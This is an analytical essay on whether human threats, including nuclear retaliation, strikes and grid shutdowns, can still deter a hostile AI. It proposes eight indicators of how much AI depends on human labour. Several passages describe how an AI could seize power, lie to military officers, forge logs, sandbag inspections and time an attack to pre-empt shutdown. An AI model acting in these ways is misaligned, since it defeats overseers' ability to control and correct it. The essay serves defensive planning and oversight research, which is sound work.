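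Ukraine's underground sites and Yandex's secret ones are early steps towards real protection, but they house ordinary cloud services. Hiding a campus that trains leading AI models would be much harder, since satellites can photograph the construction and the power company knows where the electricity goes. Small, scattered sites would be harder to spot, but communication between them would be slower and the AI would have many more buildings to maintain.

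### Would nuclear retaliation survive?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest kind of retaliation to stop, because even a few that get through do enormous damage. Deterrence between nuclear states depends on the second strike, a country's ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. An enemy with better AI could try to destroy the weapons before they are fired, cut the communications that carry the launch order, or shoot down the remaining missiles.

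Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that second-strike capability will probably survive, in large part because of submarines. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but navies could respond with jamming and decoys. Because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, the attacker would need to find every submarine at once. The attacker also couldn't test the plan beforehand.

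Pimpale thinks submarines will become easier to find. In some conditions they leave a wake that radar satellites can detect, and a large enough fleet of satellites could watch every ocean. But satellites would reveal a submarine only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to keep following it, and today's drones aren't autonomous enough to do that. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether a large lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, also doubts that an attacker could disarm a major power just by finding and destroying its weapons. Camouflage and decoys are cheap, and an attacker would use up much of its arsenal bombarding stretches of ocean.

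Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasise how little time missile defenders have. A land-based missile flies between the United States and Russia or China in less than 30 minutes, and defenders must tell the warheads from the decoys in that time. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Pimpale believes that cheaper production could put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit within a superpower's normal defence budget, but that even this might not be enough. Orbiting interceptors keep moving, so only a few are over the launch site when a missile takes off, and the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from the same area, and many fewer of the faster modern types.

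Pimpale's plan doesn't require the interceptors to stop a whole arsenal, though, because they would face only what was left after a surprise attack. Suppose a country has 300 missiles, the attack destroys 95% of them, and the defences stop 90% of the rest. One or two would get through. Many academics would say that this is still enough to deter any sane government, but American planners have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

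The essay disagrees most sharply with Winter-Levy and Lalwani about the longer term. It argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time to build its own AI and find better ways to protect its ability to retaliate. China could do that. Russia has almost no AI industry, so its weapons would continue to deter an invasion while the rest of its power withered, until it became vulnerable to the kind of political collapse that ended the Soviet Union.

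Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but have had very little success in forcing it to do what they want. This is good evidence that a rich country can't easily coerce a poor one that has nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence about a world in which one side's technology is decades ahead, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion.

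In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure who is right. They note that the weapons use old, simple technology and aren't connected to a network, but that an AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. They expect threatened governments to respond by letting more people order a launch, or by automating retaliation. Either would make the threat more credible and an accidental war more likely.

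### How long would the defences take to build?

Pimpale's scenario takes place between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that AI keeps advancing at about its recent speed. The longer article estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need another two to five years before it could disarm a rival, so between about 2034 and 2043. The software half of this forecast already looks too late, since AI writes most of the code at some leading companies. Progress in designing and testing hardware is a better guide to when interceptors will get cheap, and Pimpale concedes that it would eventually depend on how quickly people could run experiments.

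Defences take time to build, however clever their designers are. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, was three years. A rival could use that time to build more warheads or sabotage the unfinished shield.

Winter-Levy argues that no country can fill the oceans with sensors or the sky with interceptors in secret, so its rivals would have time to respond, often with cheap measures such as netting over roads and dummy launchers. But if AI got better at analysing pictures and signals that a country already collects, nobody outside would know, and a rival could lose its hiding places without warning.

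These arguments also apply to an AI's defences. People would notice missile batteries around a data centre and could strike before they were ready. Defences that look like ordinary business precautions would give less warning. Since the attacks of 2026, cloud companies have had good commercial reasons to buy air defences, bury their cables and hide their backup sites.

### An opponent that can restart from copies

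The debate about nuclear retaliation assumes that the target is a government, which would be horrified to lose a single city. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* objects that an AI could be content to lose 99% of its own side if its enemy lost everything, because it could restart from backups or surviving copies and the remaining 1% could rebuild without opposition. The author largely agrees, replying that an opponent would be willing to attack with a much smaller advantage if it cared mainly about the distant future, could recover from damage and tolerated risk.

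This removes much of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case. The size of the ocean and the difficulty of recognising decoys are the same for any attacker. But their case also relies on a president's doubts about an untested plan, on moral and political limits to the use of nuclear weapons, and on the need to destroy nearly every warhead. An AI might not have any of these doubts, limits or needs. Its defence only has to leave it better off attacking than keeping the peace, and hardening can change which option is better long before it makes the AI invulnerable.

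Some threats that would deter a government would hardly deter an AI. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state could get round missile defences by threatening to cause a nuclear winter by detonating its own stockpile. The people making the threat would starve, but an AI doesn't need food and would lose little except some solar power.

An AI that lost 99% of its infrastructure would be in serious trouble unless it was already self-sufficient. Even a self-sufficient AI would need nearly seven years to recover at Forethought's one-year doubling time, and 40 years at today's six-year doubling time. The surviving 1% would also have to include working power stations and repair robots as well as backups.

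The reader also assumes that nobody would be left to interfere. If people or a rival AI survived, what remained of the AI would be easy to attack for years. An AI in a world with several comparable AIs might therefore fear losing half its computers nearly as much as a government would, because the others would take its place while it recovered.

Some AIs may care about the particular copy that is running, and these would be easier to deter, but people can't safely assume it.

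### When the AI runs the defences

An AI that people had already put in charge of their interceptors wouldn't have to build its own. Pimpale expects that by the 2030s, the United States and China will have integrated AI agents into their militaries and defence suppliers as far as they can. A hostile AI in that position could give a false location for a target, delay a warning or tell a general that the missiles weren't ready. These tactics don't depend on the cost-exchange ratio, and they could become possible well before the dates in Pimpale's scenario.

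It also weakens the argument from visible construction. If an AI persuaded a government to buy a missile shield against foreign enemies, people would see it being built and feel safer. They would not learn that the AI controlled the shield until they tried to bomb a data centre.

Formal verification could help with part of this problem by letting people prove that a launcher's software obeys only orders carrying the right cryptographic signature. But they couldn't use it to prove that the AI advising them is honest, because nobody knows how to write a specification for honest advice.

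Keeping some weapons and switches away from AI altogether is better protection, and nuclear forces offer a model. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The commander can read the letter without any network, so an AI that controlled every network still couldn't be sure of stopping the submarine.

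But the letter wouldn't help against an AI that took over without a nuclear attack, since the commander would have no reason to open it. A commander cut off from the government might also be unable to tell an AI's forged messages from real ones. Governments that wanted a similar safeguard against AI would have to decide in advance what signs of a takeover the crew should look for, and which data centres or power lines to attack if they saw them.

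## Measurements that would show human threats have lost their force

People who rely on threats to restrain an AI need to notice when those threats are weakening, preferably while they can still respond. After the Second World War, intelligence analysts in the United States began to list signs that an enemy was about to deploy troops or launch missiles, so that they would know what to watch for. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They use "indicator" for a sign that people have decided to watch for, and "indication" for evidence that it is happening.

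### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator of whether threats still deter an AI should meet four criteria:

1. It tracks one part of the test for a credible threat: whether people can act, whether they would, whether enough of the action gets through, or whether the AI minds the loss.
2. It changes before the threat is gone.
3. Somebody the AI doesn't control can measure it.
4. People have agreed beforehand which value is dangerous.

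The number of humanoid robots shipped does poorly on the first criterion, because it could double without a single power station needing fewer staff.

The second criterion often conflicts with the need for convincing evidence. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it is hard to find indicators that give early warning and can't easily be dismissed by sceptics. She was talking about AI speeding up AI research, where benchmark scores come early but prove little. A company that sees its own discoveries accelerating has very clear evidence, but gets it very late. Physical work has the same problem. A robot that repairs a pump in a laboratory is an early but weak sign. A chip plant that runs for a year without staff would convince almost anyone, but by then a strike there would be useless.

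A warning has to come earlier if the measurement is changing faster or people need longer to respond. Suppose a threat fails when the measurement falls to 10,000, and people would need three years to build a replacement, such as a network of hand-operated switches. They have to start building at 80,000 if the measurement halves every year, and at 640,000 if it halves every six months.

The third criterion rules out a lot of convenient data. An AI that runs a factory's software can alter the factory's records, but it has much less influence over an inspector who walks through the building with a notebook.

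Agreeing on danger levels in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers define their thresholds precisely enough to trigger a response. According to *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a summary of an intelligence analysis technique, a shared list of indicators can also make disagreements less personal, because people argue about the criteria instead of each other's judgement. A CIA paper on early warning says that analysts hesitate to warn because they fear raising false alarms, being wrong or annoying their superiors. An agreed danger level may make warning less of a personal risk, because the analyst can point to a number that has crossed it.

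### The number of people AI needs

Cotra would most like to track how many people it takes to sustain an AI population of millions. She thinks it matters a great deal whether the answer is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because an AI could coerce or win over a few thousand people much more easily than millions.

The table shows why by comparing each number with the world's population of about 8.3 billion and giving the cost of hiring everyone at $1 million a year.

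| People needed | Share of the world's population | Yearly cost at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 in 280 | $30 trillion |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,300 | $1 trillion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 83,000 | $100 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 830,000 | $10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8.3 million | $1 billion |

Thirty trillion dollars is about a quarter of what the world produces in a year, so no AI could buy that many people at that price. Ten billion dollars is less than a twentieth of what Amazon plans to invest this year. A thousand people could live in one guarded compound, where an AI could feed and watch them all.

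Anyone tracking the number of people needed to keep AI running must first choose the period it covers. AI processors last for years, so a one-year count would leave out almost everyone who makes chips, while a ten-year count would include them. The one-year count is therefore smaller and would reach a dangerous level sooner.

Skills and location matter as well. Ten thousand experienced line workers spread across many countries could bargain much harder than the same number of people in one city who only follow an AI's instructions through an earpiece.

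Payrolls are a poor guide to how many people AI needs. A company may keep staff it could do without, particularly if the law requires them, and a growing company may hire more people even as each plant needs fewer. The best evidence comes from occasions when people are absent, such as strikes, epidemics and long holidays. For example, Samsung reported that its 2024 strike did not disrupt production, though the company had an interest in saying so.

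### What Cotra and Lee would watch

Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, asked what they would expect to see within two or three years if Cotra's ten-year forecast was on track. Cotra wanted one graph of how robot hands are improving and another of how fast factories are making humanoids. If the hands are still bad, she would like to know whether nobody knows how to build a great one, or whether somebody could build one for $100 million but nobody has found it worth the money. She would also watch the AI that controls robots. Google DeepMind had shown robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings, and if that technology stagnated over the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to come later.

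Lee mostly agreed, but put more weight on cost and ease of repair, which he thinks can partly make up for clumsiness. If robots were very cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people might redesign machines with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would therefore persuade him that he was wrong.

Lee and Cotra disagreed about whether to look for humanoid robots in particular. Lee sees them as an early warning sign. He expects most jobs to go to a specialised machine working with a person, so if robotics advanced quickly but few humanoids appeared, he would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra would count any machine that takes over tasks in the AI production stack, although she accepts that the last few tasks might require humanoids or something more exotic.

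Lee's sign could appear only after human threats had already weakened. Specialised machines could greatly reduce the number of people AI needs without any humanoids. Lee would still be right that AI needed people, but a strike would be far easier to break. His sign could also give a false alarm, since most of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 were for entertainment, research or producing training data. A better measure would count only humanoids that do paid maintenance without remote control.

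Cotra's approach of mapping who does what also has a weakness. The map is misleading unless it shows which of the remaining human tasks would halt everything else if people stopped doing them.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra also proposed measuring how much AI speeds up each stage of chip production, with randomised trials where possible. The results would help forecast growth, but they wouldn't show how much production depends on people, because a plant could double its output with AI and still produce nothing without its staff.

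### Eight indicators

A monitoring programme has to cover the threats of power cuts and physical attacks as well as strikes. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) suggests that every large power system should keep a physical means of rapid shutdown that people control and no cyberattack alone can bypass. A power system without one would be a clear warning sign.

In the table, "judgement" marks a proposed value with no published source behind it.

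| Indicator | What it measures | Who could collect it | Alarm value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | Fewest people who could keep half of today's AI computing going for one year, and for ten | Labour statisticians and independent engineers | Either number below 100,000; critical below 10,000 | Critical level: Cotra. Alarm level: judgement |
| Unattended running time | How long a large data centre and its power supply keep working after the staff leave | Safety inspectors, through staged tests | More than 90 days | Judgement |
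| Robots able to repair robots | Share of robot faults that other robots fix without human help | Independent test laboratories | 95% over a full year | Judgement |
| Chip-plant tasks done by machines | Share of all tasks, including repairs | Auditors inside the plants | 99%, or one plant running for a month with nobody inside | Judgement |
| Concentration of computing sites | How many sites hold 80% of the world's AI chips | Governments, from chip sales, electricity use and satellite photographs | More than 500 sites, or 10% of chips in unknown places | Judgement |
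| Recovery time after an outage | How long a badly damaged site takes to regain its computing capacity | Insurers and large customers | Less than one month | Judgement |
| Weapons and grid controls run by AI | Share that people could not operate without the AI | Military inspectors and grid regulators | Any large grid without a manual shutdown; 10% of the weapons meant for retaliation | Grids: Gruetzemacher. Weapons: judgement |
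| Rehearsed shutdown | Whether a government has practised shutting down AI sites, and how long it took | Auditors who report to the legislature | No full rehearsal in the past year, or one that took more than a day | Judgement |

Most of these values are far from being reached. Large data centres can run unattended for weeks or months at most, and the sites that drones hit in March 2026 took more than six months to repair.

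A threat could weaken quickly as the share of robot faults that other robots can fix nears 100%, because the last few percentage points extend the fleet's life more than all the earlier progress. Suppose every robot breaks down once a month. If other robots can fix 90% of the faults, the fleet shrinks by a tenth each month, and half of it is gone in under seven months. At 95%, half the fleet survives for about 13 months. At 99%, half survives for nearly six years, which might be long enough to build a robot factory.

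The figure of 90 days for unattended running is a guess at the longest strike people could endure if it also cut off their own electricity. The AI's endurance matters only in comparison with theirs. If hospitals and waterworks could manage for 30 days without the grid and data centres for only three, a blackout would be a believable threat. Gruetzemacher argues that reserves of food, medicine and backup power would make officials more willing to order an emergency shutdown, which would make the threat of a shutdown more credible. People can therefore strengthen this threat without changing the AI.

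None of the eight indicators directly measures people's willingness to shut an AI down. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can keep the power to stop an AI while facing strong pressure to leave it running. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), this pressure may come from lost revenue, essential services that rely on the AI, powerful investors, or officials who have staked their reputations on it. A government could track some of this pressure by estimating each year what a one-week shutdown would cost. If the estimate rose from 1% of yearly output to 10%, the switches would still work as well as before, but an AI would have good reason to doubt that anyone would use them.

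Physical measurements cannot show whether the AI minds the loss, because that depends on its goals, which people would have to infer from its behaviour or internal workings.

A single alarm wouldn't mean deterrence had ended, since another threat might still work. An alarm about weapons and grid controls would be more serious than most, because it would affect several threats at once. Businesses have their own reasons to keep people in control of infrastructure. SecurityBrief UK reports that the consultancy Gartner wants operators of critical infrastructure to keep an override that only authorised people can use, in case a misconfigured AI shuts something down by mistake.

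### How the indicators could mislead

Nobody is likely to notice when AI first becomes able to manage without humans. Cotra makes this point about AI research in Planned Obsolescence. She thinks today's agents would get stuck within weeks if every human researcher stopped work, but she can't rule out that tens of thousands of them would make slight progress over several years. No company would hand its research over to AI to find out. A chip maker has even less reason to lock out its engineers to see whether its plant could keep running at 3% of normal output. Governments could pay for such a test at an old plant or a small data centre, but the result might not apply to the newest ones.

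The ambiguous period that Cotra expects could also paralyse governments. In a story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), privately owned robots learn to mine and manufacture everything needed to make more robots. It is unclear, and hotly debated, whether the robots could also defend themselves. One political party sides with the robotics companies, the other sides with the existing military industry, and legislatures decide nothing. The story's dates are already doubtful, since humanoid robots can do almost any human job in it by 2027, but the paralysis is believable. Danger levels would help only if both sides agreed to them before knowing which side the result would favour.

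An AI might hide what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models now more often tell tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) cites studies in which models did badly on evaluations to conceal their capabilities. A robot under an AI's control could do the same by fumbling repairs whenever an inspector was watching. If it could fix 99% of faults but fixed only 80% in the test, the inspector would conclude that half the fleet would be gone in about three months, when it would actually take nearly six years.

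Abilities in daily use are harder to hide, because people would notice a mine shipping copper with no miners. So measurements of real workplaces are more trustworthy than tests of what a robot can do, but they will miss any abilities the AI is saving for later.

False data could make people overestimate or underestimate the force of their threats. An AI that kept the maintenance logs could exaggerate how often it called for human help, which would make people overconfident about a strike. It could also invent secret backup sites, so that people gave up on a threat that would still have worked. Inspectors could check a random sample of sites in person and compare the logs with records that are hard to fake, such as deliveries of spare parts.

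A successful drill is weak evidence too. If a crew disconnects a data centre in 40 minutes, that shows the crew knows where the breakers are and has permission to open them. It doesn't show what would happen if somebody had forged an order to stand down, cut the telephones and bribed the shift manager. A second team could play the AI and try all of these. Drills should also cover restoring power and networks, because Gruetzemacher warns that an AI that people have contained but not eliminated may start up again at that point.

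Finally, an AI might become independent by a route that nobody is measuring, such as Cotra's tiny self-copying machines. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes another route, machine industry in space, which would at first depend on Earth for precision parts and then make more and more of its own. An AI could use such industry to reduce its exposure to human intervention without defeating anyone. But the paper's estimate is that this would take decades, or as long as a century, and rocket launches are easy to see, so the possibility is a poor reason to neglect the indicators on Earth.

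### Does anyone already measure this?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and China's AI safety framework all cover loss of control, according to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Policymakers still have no shared understanding of what "loss of control" means in practice, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

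Researchers have mostly proposed indicators of how AI systems behave. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that only looked right in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. They report that all seven have already appeared in experiments or real use. Their warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any of these behaviours, to 5, when controls have failed and corrections no longer work.

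Those levels could change independently of how much an AI physically depends on people. An AI might constantly deceive its users, and so reach level 4, while still relying on people for all its electricity. Another might behave perfectly until it no longer needed them. The worst case is an AI that behaves badly and no longer needs people, so governments need to measure both behaviour and dependence. The two measurements overlap slightly, because the unauthorised acquisition of resources includes recruiting human helpers.

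AI developers mainly watch capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they most often decide what risk is acceptable by setting thresholds for what a model can do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) suggests also tracking how much code AI agents write, whether they can do research tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful staff find the agents. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she would like to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, since that shows how much authority people have handed over. The thresholds and the proposed measures all concern digital work.

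Gruetzemacher comes closest to measuring physical dependence. He lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power as the infrastructure an AI needs to operate worldwide. But he treats them as things to shut down in an emergency, and doesn't propose tracking how much human labour each one requires. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a reason to track this, because it argues that what people can no longer do matters more than what AI can do.

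Crisis exercises have a similar gap. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* has included two exercises on how companies and governments would respond together to an AI security incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another, in which participants had ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. These tabletop exercises are useful practice at making decisions, but they don't test whether anyone can find the right circuit breaker. An article in The Strategist proposes an Australian crisis plan that would include data-centre operators in the discussion, and a physical rehearsal would need their help.

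Grid regulators, insurers and labour ministries probably already hold much of the missing information, but nobody has had a reason to put it together.

### What an AI would learn from published indicators

A hostile AI could use a published list of these measurements to decide what to improve next. For example, if robots kept failing to repair one another's hands, it could work on that. An AI that was waiting for the last threat to fail could also use the list to judge how soon that would happen.

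An AI would already know much of what these measurements would show. One that runs a data centre has a better idea than any inspector of how long the centre would last unattended, so keeping that figure secret would mostly keep people ignorant. Secrecy is more useful for people's own preparations, because the locations of manual switches, the names of the crews and the reasons a drill failed would be valuable to an AI that didn't have them.

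It would be sensible for a government to publish how much AI depends on people and keep the details of human defences secret. But if it announced only its successful drills, an AI would take silence to mean failure. Cotra wants AI companies to report their best internal test scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, instead of whenever they launch a product. Similarly, a government could commit to publishing how long its yearly shutdown drill took, whatever the result, without saying where it happened.

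Cotra prefers public reporting to reports that only governments see. She doubts that an agency with 10 or even 50 people could interpret the evidence fast enough, or that others would listen to its warnings. Publication would also allow well-known sceptics to examine the data and change their minds. She was discussing the speed of AI research, but her argument is even stronger for strikes, because millions of workers can hardly threaten to strike if they don't know whether anything still depends on their labour.

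Whether publishing these measurements stabilizes deterrence depends on the results. If an AI underestimates how much it would lose, accurate figures could prevent a mistake that would be disastrous for both sides. But publishing them would expose the bluff if people are bluffing, and remove any doubt that still deterred the AI. Governments might then be tempted to stop publishing, but the AI would also notice that they had stopped.

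Setting danger levels could provoke an attack. If an AI expects people to shut it down as soon as they find that it needs fewer than 100,000 workers, it has a reason to act just before they find out, or to keep the measured number just above that level. Gruetzemacher similarly warns that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take large risks. This is a reason to set danger levels early, so that an AI that expects to be shut down would still lose a great deal by attacking. The risk also affects what response people should announce. An AI has much less reason to attack first if they plan to train standby crews and return some grid controls to manual operation than if they plan to delete it.
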